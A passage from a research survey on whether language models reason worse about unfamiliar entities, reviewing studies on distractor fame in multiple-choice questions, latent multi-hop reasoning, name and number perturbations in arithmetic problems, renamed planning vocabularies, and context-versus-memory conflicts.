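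| Wrong options | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 42.5 |
| The three most famous, all more famous than the answer | 43.8 |
| High, medium and lower fame, all more famous than the answer | 42.4 |
| One very famous, two of medium fame | 40.1 |
| All less famous than the answer | 43.3 |
| One very famous, two obscure ("None of the above" is right) | 14.5 |

On average, the models did no worse with the most famous wrong options than with the least famous ones, perhaps partly because globally famous names often don't fit the question and are easy to rule out. Questions without enough suitable candidates for the third, fourth or fifth version also kept their random options, which makes the versions more alike and weakens the comparison.

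The study nevertheless reports a strong and universal bias, based largely on figures that its design guarantees. In the version with the three most famous options, every wrong option is more popular than the right one. A model that picked at random would therefore also produce a strong negative correlation between being right and the popularity of the chosen option, like the −0.88 that the study reports. For the same reason, the finding that 99.8% of errors in one test went to a more popular option is little evidence of bias. The study's correction method, which lowers the probability of famous options, raised accuracy in that version from 43.8% to 75.8%, but a program that always picked the least famous option would score 100%.

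Another argument that the model knew the answer is that many errors disappear when the wrong options are obscure. Averaged over the four collections, about 16% of answers were wrong with the famous options but right with the obscure ones. However, overall accuracy was almost the same in both versions, so about 17% must have changed in the opposite direction. Changing the options changes many answers, but in these models the changes do not consistently favour the famous options.

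The study also tested whether models failed on facts they could recall. Five models first answered questions without seeing any options, then answered the ones they had gotten right again as multiple choice, with the most famous wrong options. Together they chose the right option only 52% of the time. This is good evidence that models can fail to use what they know, but the fame of the wrong options may not be the cause. The study reports no scores for the same questions with obscure options, and some of the models had trouble with multiple choice in general. Gemma-2-9B, which chose the right option for 33.5% of the questions it had first answered correctly, scored only 29.3% on the full collection even with random options, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

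When the right answer was "None of the above", models chose it 11% of the time and the most famous option 34% of the time. The other two options received about 27% each, which suggests a modest preference for famous names. Reluctance to choose "None of the above" therefore caused more errors than this preference did.

The evidence is better for stronger models. The gaps of about nine points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, described earlier, came mostly from the famous options. On 874 questions, famous options lowered the two models' accuracy by 6.4 and 7.4 points compared with random ones, while obscure options raised it by only about 2. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before answering, still fell from 70.1% to 64.5%. These drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Famous options also don't seem to be much more plausible, since GPT-4o's plausibility ratings correlated only weakly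 with popularity (at most 0.23). Famous distractors therefore seem to mislead these models, though far less than the headline correlations imply.

All of this relies on page views as a measure of what the models find familiar. The average correlation of 0.70 between page views and the probability that models assign to a name hides a wide range, from 0.51 for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.85 for Qwen2.5-32B. Page views thus appear to be a better guide to familiarity for larger models. But the study derives familiarity from the name alone, without any question around it:

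familiarity = average of log P(token | earlier tokens in the name).

This formula also gives higher familiarity scores to names with predictable spelling, so an obscure person whose name consists of common words may score higher than a better-known person with an unusual name.

### Two facts and an unstated link

In a two-hop question, unlike a comparison, the first fact determines which second fact the model needs. An example is "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" The year, 1984, is the bridge entity, and the answer is the United States. If the model writes "1984" first, it then only has to recall which country hosted the Games that year. If it has to answer immediately, it must find the year and use it without writing it down, which researchers call latent reasoning.

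A right answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps. Text about Johansson often mentions the United States, so the model may have linked the two directly. It may also have guessed, since the United States is a reasonable answer to many questions about host countries. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025) introduces SOCRATES, a set of questions designed to remove these shortcuts. It leaves out questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training, and those that models could guess or answer from only part of the question.

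The study measured how often models answer a two-hop question correctly when they know both of its facts. The best models did so 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country but only 5% of the time when it was a year. The models did much better when they could write out their reasoning.

The rarity of the bridge entity's name can't explain this contrast, because a year such as 1984 is very common in text. How text uses the name may matter more. Articles about France state its capital, currency and president, while 1984 mostly appears as a detail in articles about something else. A model may therefore learn many facts that start from France but few that start from 1984. That would fit a finding about small models trained from scratch. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models could combine two facts only when the second came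 from a group that had also served as second steps in training.

Familiarity has to mean more here than how often an entity is mentioned. A bridge entity, such as a year, can be mentioned often and still be a poor starting point for recalling the next fact. A benchmark that replaces Barack Obama with an obscure politician would miss this difficulty if the bridge entity were a year in both questions.

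### Facts in memory and facts in the prompt

If unfamiliarity were the main reason models have trouble combining facts, facts they have never seen should cause the most trouble. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) provide a test in *ImplicitHop*. They built one set of questions from real facts in knowledge graphs, which record how entities are related, and another from artificial graphs described in ordinary language. This let them compare facts that open models had learned in pretraining with facts supplied in the prompt. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

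The models were much more accurate when the prompt supplied the facts than when they had to use facts learned in pretraining. Accuracy fell sharply in both settings as the chains became longer.

A model can't have learned facts about an artificial graph in pretraining, so prior exposure does not seem to explain why the facts are easy to combine. Much of the difficulty seems to come from retrieving one fact from memory and then using it to retrieve another without writing anything down. But a prompt that states every fact also contains the answer, so the model only has to choose from a short list of names, whereas a model working from memory has to produce the name itself.

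Detkov and colleagues report no results with reasoning switched on, so ImplicitHop does not show how much of the shortfall would disappear if the models wrote out the steps. Written reasoning made a large difference on SOCRATES, which suggests that much of the shortfall would disappear.

Some models fail to combine facts even when the prompt states them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. Each prompt gave the birth years of three people, stated that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and ended with an unfinished sentence about the birth year of one of those others. To complete it, a model had to find the matching person and then that person's birth year. Guessing among the three years would be correct 33.3% of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers (the standard design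 for language models) reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of that advantage.

The same models scored at least 99.1% when the prompt stated the person's year directly and contained no unrelated text. So they could copy a fact stated about a person, but could hardly follow a link from one name to another. The task required no knowledge of the people, so this is a general weakness in latent reasoning.

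Familiarity matters more in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), which fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one learned in pretraining. Suppose a model learns from fine-tuning that an invented woman was born in Norway. It may then be able to name the capital of her country of birth, because it already knows a great deal about Norway. It would probably fail if she was born in an invented country whose capital it had also learned from fine-tuning.

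The results of this experiment may depend on how the model learned the facts rather than how often it has seen the names. Pretraining presents a natural fact in many sentences and alongside many related facts, while fine-tuning may present an invented one in only a few forms. Facts about obscure real entities probably fall in between. A model may have seen a councillor's dates of office in a few documents, which could be enough to answer a direct question about the dates but not to use them as a step towards another answer.

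### Stronger models without written steps

Newer models are better at latent reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests models on facts they already know, with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly, and did better than the later Opus 4.5, so progress has not been steady across releases.

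Adding the extra hop reduced Claude Opus 4's correct answers by about three-quarters and Gemini 3 Pro's by less than half. Some of that drop could come from recall errors, because a longer chain requires the model to recall more facts. A model may also recall a fact when asked directly but fail to retrieve it as a hidden step. Scores on the complete question can't distinguish this from retrieving the fact but failing to use it in the next step.

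*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports another large improvement, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to its GPT-6 Astra, on multi-hop questions answered without written reasoning. On a selection of problems that Sol handled badly, Astra was good at some, fair at others and still bad at the rest. The author chose these problems to illustrate Astra's limits, so they don't show how often it would fail on ordinary questions. Still, the results show that earlier models' low scores are not a fixed limit for language models, and that even a very strong model combines facts unevenly when it can't write down the steps.

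### How poor combining could create an accuracy gap

A general weakness in combining facts lowers accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar questions alike, so it would not create an accuracy gap on its own. It could even shrink or hide one. In the earlier example of yes-or-no questions that need three facts, differences in recall alone produced scores of 93% and 71%. Suppose the model combined the facts in only half the cases where it recalled all three, and guessed otherwise. The scores would fall to 71% and 61%, and the gap would shrink from 22 points to 11.

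A gap can arise, however, if familiar questions need less combining. Many documents state directly who the wife of the 44th US president is, so a model can answer without first working out that he is Obama. Few documents would offer the same help with the wife of an obscure councillor described only by office. As an invented example, suppose a model knows every fact about both groups of people and combines two facts successfully half the time, whoever they concern. If its training text also contained the complete answer to 60% of the familiar questions and to none of the unfamiliar ones, it would score

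0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%

on the familiar questions and 50% on the unfamiliar ones. The 30-point gap would look like worse reasoning about obscure people, although the model reasons equally badly about everyone.

Such stored answers can be detected when the facts change. If developers teach a model that a company has a new chief executive, the model may name that person correctly but still give the predecessor's birthplace when asked where the company's chief executive was born. It would then be answering the two-hop question from a separately stored link between the company and the birthplace, which the update did not change.

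Latent combining is unlikely to explain much of the gap on CoLoTa, because Toroghi and colleagues had every model write out its reasoning. Errors in recall are a more plausible cause. However, *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model can in principle take two hops within one written step, so a short explanation may still involve some latent combining.

Researchers could separate these causes with paired questions about familiar and unfamiliar entities. They would first confirm that the model recalls both facts needed for each question, and exclude questions whose answers the training text links directly to the starting entity. They would then ask the remaining questions with and without written reasoning. If the model did worse on unfamiliar entities only when it answered without written steps, that would show that it is worse at combining facts about them internally. If it did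 equally badly on both groups without written steps and equally well with them, the weakness in combining facts internally would apply regardless of familiarity.

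## Problems that state every needed fact in the prompt

When a question states every fact needed to answer it, such as the dates of two councillors' terms, missing knowledge can't explain a wrong answer. Either the model's reasoning failed or something it had learned about the names interfered.

Tests of this kind change names, numbers, or words for actions. An example is the problem "Alice has 12 apples and gives 5 to Bob. How many does she have left?" Replacing Alice with a rare name doesn't make the problem itself any harder. Replacing 12 and 5 with 4,812 and 2,937 keeps the steps but makes the subtraction harder. Replacing "gives" with an invented verb defined in the prompt requires the model to apply the definition instead of relying on what it knows about giving. Only the change of name directly tests whether familiar entities make reasoning easier. In the published studies, new names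 usually have the smallest effect and new words for actions the largest.

### Names and numbers in school arithmetic

The best-known test of this kind uses GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, which have been public since 2021. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of them into templates with slots for names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways to make 50 test sets of 100 problems. It tested 25 models from 2024 or earlier on these sets, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and Llama 3 8B, usually with eight worked examples in the prompt.

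Scores varied between the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and by about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. To find out why, Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and the numbers separately. Average scores stayed close to those on the original problems when only the names changed, fell further when only the numbers changed, and fell furthest when both did. The researchers concluded that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally, and found it concerning that names made any difference.

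The small effect of names is the more relevant result for entity familiarity. However, the templates used common names, foods and currencies, so the experiment replaced one familiar name with another.

An earlier study, *Robustness of Named Entity Replacements for In-Context Learning* (Goodarzi, Kagita and colleagues, 2023), did vary how common the names were, drawing on a list of 4,250 first names from mortgage applications. It put one name at a time into simple stories, puzzles about family relationships and GSM8K problems, and tested Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Depending on the name and the task, Flan-T5-XL's test accuracy ranged from 2.7 points below to 8 points above its accuracy with the original names. But accuracy did not correlate with the name's frequency, the number of tokens it was split into, or the perplexity of the prompt, a measure of how improbable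 the text is according to the model.

The 8-point gain exaggerates the effect of a good name because it comes from a majority vote over the ten best names, and voting often raises accuracy by itself. On the same task, even the worst name gave accuracy more than 2 points higher than the original names did, perhaps because the researchers replaced several names with one. On GSM8K, the best and worst names changed test accuracy by less than a point, though Flan-T5-XL solved only about a tenth of those problems.

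These results count against the idea that a rare name disrupts the reasoning procedure, at least within the range of frequencies on the list. But a first name in a story about lollipops is only a label. A model has learned much more about Barack Obama than about the name Douglas, and that knowledge can help or interfere even when a problem doesn't require it.

### Whether the drops are real

Much of the variation in GSM-Symbolic could be chance. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of

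√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 4 points.

The highest and lowest of 50 such scores typically differ by about 4.5 standard deviations, or 18 points. Some problems are easier than others, which narrows the spread. If a model always solved 60 of the problems and had an even chance on each of the other 40, the typical range would be about 14 points. The reported ranges of 12 and 15 points are therefore roughly what one would expect from a model whose ability never changed. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, used the paper as a case study to argue that evaluations of language models need better statistics.

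Mirzadeh and colleagues also point out that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original problems than was typical on the altered ones. Although chance alone should favour the originals only about half the time, this is weaker evidence than it looks because all 25 models took the same 100 original problems. If those happened to be slightly easier than the altered versions, nearly every model would show a drop.

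They do seem to be slightly easier. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the altered problems contain larger numbers on the whole, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. They measured the size of the numbers in each problem as

γ = Σ log₁₀(n),

where the sum runs over all the whole numbers written as digits. A problem with 20 and 12 lollipops has γ = 1.30 + 1.08 = 2.38. With 200 and 120 it has γ = 4.38, since each extra digit adds 1.

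Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the open models, using a statistical model with a separate difficulty for each template. Only 8 of the 20 showed a significant change between original and altered problems, even before a correction for running 20 tests. For 4 of those 8, the change was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for γ. The effect also depended on the worked examples. For 5 of the 8 models, it disappeared in all four other prompt formats they tried, two in ordinary language and two that asked for a short computer program.

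A non-significant result doesn't prove that the change had no effect, because a comparison based on only 100 original problems could easily miss a drop of two or three points. But the result leaves little support for the claim that these models in general can't reason about altered problems. Memorisation could also explain some of any remaining drop, because the original problems may have been in the training data.

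Mirzadeh and colleagues got the most dramatic result in their 2024 paper by adding a clause that looks relevant but isn't, such as a remark that five of the kiwis Oliver picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, using newly written clauses because the original ones were never released. Across all the new questions, accuracy fell about as much as before, but many of the clauses could reasonably have affected the answer. On the 117 of the 945 questions where GPT-5.5 judged the clause irrelevant, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is within the range of chance. With so few questions, a real drop of a few points could go undetected, but a drop as large as the original could not.

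### One puzzle with different numbers

Chance is a much less likely explanation for the results in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026). In its puzzle, called Alice in Wonderland, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. If she has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, each brother has 7 sisters.

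A 2023 version of GPT-4 answered four versions of a problem that differed only in their two numbers, none larger than 7. It attempted each version 60 times per type of prompt, and was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. A model with the same ability on both would almost never produce such a split in 60 attempts at each. The split appeared whether the prompt asked for careful thinking or only the answer.

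Control questions about the same family showed that the models could handle the parts of the puzzle. Told that Alice has N brothers and M sisters, they reliably said how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M) and how many girls there are in total (M + 1). The last control has the same answer as the puzzle, so the addition wasn't the obstacle. The models seem to have trouble taking the brother's point of view and remembering to count Alice. The controls are easier than the puzzle, though, so they don't prove that a model can combine the parts.

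Reasoning models such as o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better on average, but their accuracy still varied widely between versions of the puzzle. Exposure to the puzzle can hide this weakness. When Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Alice problems, it went from zero to strong performance on all versions. They suspect that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar exposure, because its results on puzzles published before its release differed from its results on newer ones.

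The puzzle shows that a model can fail to apply one rule consistently even when every word is familiar. The numbers from 1 to 7 are all extremely common, and the name and family relations stay the same, so the results don't show that rare inputs cause errors. Inconsistency between a familiar and an unfamiliar question isn't enough to show that familiarity is responsible. A researcher also needs to know how much the model's answers vary between equally familiar versions. Four pairs of numbers are too few to identify what makes one pair harder than another.

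Mirzadeh and colleagues connect such results to token bias, a term from a 2024 paper by Jiang and colleagues. A model has token bias if changing a single token in a logic problem changes its reasoning when it shouldn't. Jiang and colleagues reported, with statistical guarantees, that most models of the time had a strong token bias. The term describes the problem but doesn't explain it. The new token might be rarer or suggest a different answer, or the change might be one of the many small ones to which a model responds unpredictably.

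### Training models to use symbols

If specific names and numbers distract a model, one remedy is to remove them before it reasons. Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, trained models to do this for school arithmetic. Suppose a problem states that Li is 12 and Jung is 2 years older, and asks for Jung's age. The method has four steps:

1. Replace the numbers with symbols, so that 12 becomes in0 and 2 becomes in1.
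2. Have the trained model solve the problem in symbols, giving out0 = in0 + in1.
3. Extract the equations from its answer.
4. Put the numbers back and let an equation solver calculate the result, 14.

The models first learned from worked solutions in symbols, then from reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards good answers. One reward depended on whether the equations gave the correct result. The other measured how close they were to the expected equations:

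reward = maximum × (1 − edits needed / length of the longer version).

If the model wrote out0 = in0 − in1 in the example, one of the five symbols would be wrong, so it would receive 80% of this reward.

Gao and colleagues tested Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mathstral models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the method almost eliminated the drop in accuracy caused by changed numbers and clearly reduced the harm from irrelevant clauses. On the GSM-Symbolic problems with new names and numbers, models trained with the method scored higher than models trained or prompted in other ways, and their scores varied less between problem sets.

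Some of this robustness is built into the method. After the first step, the model no longer receives the numbers and the equation solver does the arithmetic, so larger numbers can hardly cause errors. A much bigger model, Llama-3.3-70B, carried out that first step, so the small models also had help identifying the relevant numbers. The small models' scores also rose on other mathematics and general reasoning tests, which is better evidence that the training changed the models themselves.

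The same approach might help with unfamiliar names. A model could replace Liau Hiok-hian and Virginia Raggi with A and B, check whether the terms overlap, and then restore the names. If that removed a gap on questions that state every fact, the names themselves would have caused the gap. In a closed-book question, the model needs the names to recall the dates, so replacing the names could help only after the model had written the dates down.

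### Planning with renamed actions

The words for actions and relations in a problem express its rules, while names and numbers fill in the details. Planning researchers often change the action and relation words in Blocksworld, a simple domain in which a robot hand moves blocks between a table and stacks. Each problem gives the rules for each action, a starting arrangement and a goal, and the model has to list actions that lead from the starting arrangement to the goal.

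Each rule states what must be true before an action and what the action changes. To stack block A on block B, the hand must be holding A, and B must be clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. Afterwards, A is on B, A is clear, and the hand is empty. The table shows this action in the ordinary vocabulary and in two invented ones.

| | Ordinary words | Meaningless words | Misleading words |
|---|---|---|---|
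| Action | stack A B | act3 A B | unstack A B |
| Must be true before | holding A, clear B | p4 A, p2 B | dropped A, covered B |
| Becomes true | on A B, clear A, hand-empty | p1 A B, p2 A, p5 | under A B, covered A, hand-full |
| Stops being true | holding A, clear B | p4 A, p2 B | dropped A, covered B |

As long as each version uses its own vocabulary consistently in the rules, starting arrangement and goal, all three have the same solutions, and a conventional planning program would find the same plan in each. A language model can use its knowledge of English in the first version, where picking something up obviously means holding it. That knowledge is useless in the second version and misleading in the third.

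*EvoPlan* (2026) describes two standard renamed versions of Blocksworld. Mystery Blocksworld, which comes from a 2023 benchmark called PlanBench, uses misleading English words, and Randomized Blocksworld uses gibberish. Language models that planned directly, without a planning program or other tools, solved none of the problems in either version, according to earlier results that EvoPlan reproduces. (Researchers don't use the names consistently, and some call a version with meaningless symbols Mystery Blocksworld.)

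When a model fails completely, we can't tell how much the vocabulary matters compared with everything else that makes planning hard. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, therefore renamed a growing share of the actions and relations in 40 Blocksworld problems. They asked Qwen 2.5-72B to reason through the steps before giving its plan, then used a program to run each plan and check that it worked.

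| Share of words made meaningless | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5 |
| 25% | 62.5 |
| 50% | 47.5 |
| 75% | 37.5 |
| 100% | 40.0 |

The model solved 27 of the 40 problems when they were written in ordinary words and 16 when they were written in meaningless ones. Forty problems are too few to give much weight to the differences between neighbouring rows, but the overall decline is clear. The problems and their shortest solutions stayed the same, so the change in vocabulary must have caused the decline.

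Some of the decline, however, could come from mistakes in copying unfamiliar symbols rather than from worse planning. The model never refused to answer, and the extra failures were malformed actions and actions whose conditions weren't met. A malformed line, or one with a word from outside the new vocabulary, made the whole plan fail, even if the model had worked out the right moves.

Reasoning models from 2025 no longer fail completely when the words change. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 solved 89% of Blocksworld problems in ordinary words and 56% when random English words replaced them. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 92% to 44%. Both models still lost much of their accuracy, although the change doesn't affect the logic. The earlier tests used different problems, so the rise from zero is only a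 rough measure of progress.

### Unfamiliar words or misleading ones

Obadinma and Zhu mainly wanted to find out how bad the effect could get. They compared random English words with two other vocabularies, one from a language model asked to propose deceptive names and one from an automated search for names that made planning fail. Besides Blocksworld, they used two simple grid tasks, reaching an object and unlocking a door with a key. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved without outside help.

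| Task and model | Original words | Random English words | Deceptive words | Words chosen by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89 | 56 | 55 | 33 |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92 | 44 | 72 | 40 |
| Reaching an object, DeepSeek-R1 | 97 | 94 | 57 | 29 |
| Reaching an object, o4-mini | 100 | 94 | 77 | 60 |
| Unlocking a door, DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 73 | 63 | 14 |
| Unlocking a door, o4-mini | 93 | 57 | 70 | 16 |

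The paper reports that the chosen vocabularies cut success by over 70%, but this doesn't hold in every test. DeepSeek-R1 lost more than four-fifths of its successes on the door task and about 63% on Blocksworld. When it could act one step at a time and see the result of each action, its success at reaching an object fell only from 100% to 92%.

Using random English words changed how well each word matched its role in the problem. Rarity can't explain the resulting drop, because the words were ordinary. Obadinma and Zhu also report that high perplexity and very long inputs were not the main causes of failure.

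It is harder to establish whether the words misled the models. Deceptive names hurt DeepSeek-R1's performance more than random ones in both grid tasks, but made no real difference in Blocksworld. They hurt o4-mini's performance less than random words in two of the three tasks. Deceptive names are evidently not reliably worse than random ones. The search found much worse vocabularies, but it selected them because they caused failures, whatever the reason, and it favoured words far in meaning from the originals. The study did not test meaningless strings. If such strings did as much damage as the chosen words, losing the helpful cues of ordinary English would be enough to explain the result, but if they did much less, the chosen words must be misleading the models.

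In a further test, DeepSeek-R1 translated the chosen vocabularies back into common-sense terms. It recovered most of the original meanings, even for vocabularies that had made its plans fail, and then planned successfully with its own translations. This suggests that the model could interpret the rules and could plan, but often failed when it had to do both at once.

In the task of reaching an object, the model's written reasoning also contained fewer phrases that signal self-correction, such as "wait", when the chosen vocabulary made most plans fail. These phrases appeared about 4 times per response, compared with about 34 when the chosen vocabulary did little harm. The model may have stopped detecting its errors, or it may have ended its reasoning early on problems it couldn't interpret.

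CosmicAI's *Exploring the question “Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning”* (2026) describes an experiment with computer programs that could distinguish between the two explanations. One version swaps the meanings of familiar symbols such as + and −, while the other uses symbols from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script for addition, subtraction and other operations. The prompt states the new rules in both versions. Of 11 models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro followed them reliably across three kinds of task, and even it failed on programs with nested loops and other complex structure. CosmicAI does not give separate scores for the swapped and unfamiliar symbols, so the results don't show whether misleading symbols are worse than unknown ones.

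These renaming experiments show that models depend on the words that express a rule. They are weaker evidence about obscure people and places, because the questions about the councillors and the presidents use the same ordinary words, such as "council" and "meet". The results matter most for specialised fields, where the relations may be as unfamiliar as the entities.

### When famous names get in the way

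Familiarity can also be a disadvantage. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) give the example of a prompt that says Harry hugged Voldemort, then asks how friendly Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort are. A model has learned from many texts that the two are enemies, so the hug may hardly affect its answer. If the prompt instead says Susie hugged Alia, the hug may affect the answer more because the model has little other information about them.

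To measure this, they defined an entity's susceptibility, which is how much the model's answers about it depend on what the prompt states. In symbols, it is the mutual information between the context C and the answer A,

susceptibility = H(A) − H(A | C),

where H stands for uncertainty. Suppose a prompt states half the time that the capital of Slovenia is Ljubljana and half the time that it is Oz. A model that always repeats the prompt has a susceptibility of 1 bit, because its answer depends entirely on the context. A model that always answers Ljubljana has a susceptibility of 0.

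Du and colleagues calculated susceptibility scores for the Pythia models, using 122 kinds of relation and a mix of real and invented entities. In one model they examined closely, entities with more mentions in the training text, or more links in a database of facts, had lower scores, meaning that new statements about familiar entities changed the model's answers less.

When a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, the model could be less accurate about familiar entities than obscure ones, reversing the usual gap. For example, if a prompt correctly reports that a company has just replaced its chief executive, the model may still name the old one if the company is famous, but give the new name if it is obscure. When the prompt agrees with what the model learned, that knowledge can make up for errors in processing the prompt. A test that supplies every fact may therefore favour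 familiar entities or obscure ones, depending on whether those facts match the training data.

The Pythia models are old and small, but newer ones also do worse when a text departs from what they learned in training. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) started with questions that require several facts, and with passages containing those facts. One example is "Who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*?", which a model may be able to answer without any passage. They kept each question but had a language model rewrite the passages, replacing the real companies, people and places that link the question to its answer with invented ones. They told the models being tested to answer only from the text.

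Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact answer to 59.1% of the questions with the original passages and to 50.9% with the rewritten ones. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 35.0% to 24.8%. When Yun and colleagues added passages that supported plausible wrong answers, Gemini fell further to 47.7% and Qwen to 19.3%.

The first drop doesn't prove that memory overruled the text. An invented example shows why. Suppose a model finds the answer in the passage 80% of the time and otherwise relies on memory, which is right for 70% of the real facts. With the original passages it scores

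0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 94%.

The model scores 80% on the rewritten passages, where its memory can't help. That is 14 points lower than on the original passages, even though the model never favors its memory over the text. The invented names or flaws in the rewritten passages could also lower scores.

The wrong answers would help separate these causes. If the model names the real company's founder, it probably did not use the text, while another name from the passage suggests a reading or reasoning error. A third version of each question, written from the start about an invented film, would show how well the model does when its memory can neither help nor interfere.

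### Very easy questions for current models

Most of the models in these experiments are much weaker than the strongest ones of December 2026. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), provides the closest evidence on those stronger models. Its benchmark uses questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each of its 136 families of questions contains an original and three variants that rename entities, reorder clauses or change details of a picture, but require the same skill and logic.

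The main score is the probability that a model gets 16 attempts right, four at each of the four questions. Kelly and colleagues estimated it from six attempts per question. If c of the six are correct, the chance that four attempts drawn from them are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts out of c. A model that is right five times out of six gets 5/15, or 33%, for that question. The family's score is the product of the four results, so a single slip costs a great deal.

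The table gives the average scores in percent for the top five models and for Anthropic's best model on the test. None of the models could use tools.

| Model | Single attempt | All 16 attempts | All 16, mathematics and algorithms | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 96.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 77.3 |
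| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 92.5 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 62.4 |

The top five models are right on 96–98% of single attempts, but on average they get all 16 attempts right 85.8% of the time. The second figure would be much lower if their errors were spread evenly and at random. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, would get all 16 right 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶) instead of 92.4%. Its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it almost always gets wrong.

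Even very strong models can solve one version of an easy problem and fail another that needs the same reasoning. Among the 12 best models, 61–85% of the families with any failure had a failure on only one of the four questions. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models in the main comparison had trouble with the same variant, which had 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined.

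However, about 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, such as by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. One picture can be harder to make out than another that requires the same reasoning. On the mathematical and algorithmic questions, most of which are text only, the best models were nearly perfect, even when they had to get all 16 attempts right.

Those text scores depend on written reasoning. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its 16-attempt score on mathematical and algorithmic questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. The same score fell by only 3 points on vision questions. A model may follow a rule much less consistently when it answers quickly than when it reasons at length.

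The failure rates are higher than they would be for ordinary easy questions because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question or a variant only if at least one model in a panel of slightly older models had failed it. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly.

The benchmark also doesn't vary how rare the entities are. A variant may have a new name, but the name isn't chosen to be less common, so we can't tell from the scores whether current models reason worse about obscure entities. In the only errors that clearly involve familiarity, it hurt the model instead of helping. In about 8% of the wrong answers, a model gave the standard solution to a well-known puzzle whose details had changed, or accepted a false premise. To test rarity, researchers could add versions of the text questions with very common, very rare and invented names, keep everything else the same, and ask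 each version many times.

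## Models trained from scratch on controlled data

Researchers who train their own models can decide how often each entity appears in the training text and in what kind of sentence. If they change only these factors and the model's answers change, the data must be the cause, which tests of finished models can't establish. Training new models is expensive, so most of these models are tiny and learn largely from artificial text.

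Small models can learn to compare facts about two entities, although they still somewhat favor the more frequent name. But they usually can't chain facts about an entity unless those facts already appeared in chains in the training text.

### Three phases of learning to compare

Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters for two passes over about a billion tokens, mostly from the OLMo 2 corpus. They tested the models on which of two countries is larger. Models this small don't learn to answer this from ordinary text, so the researchers added training sentences that named two countries and stated which was larger. The test questions used the same wording without the answer.

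Every 200 steps, the researchers saved a copy of the model and fitted a logistic regression to its choices. If p is the probability that the model picks the country named first, the regression is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log(m₁ / m₂) + c × log(v₁ / v₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of times the two countries have appeared in training up to that point, and v₁ and v₂ are their areas. Each pair appears in both orders, so a captures a preference for the first or last position, whichever countries fill it. A large b means that the model favours the more frequent name, and a large c means that it favours the larger country.

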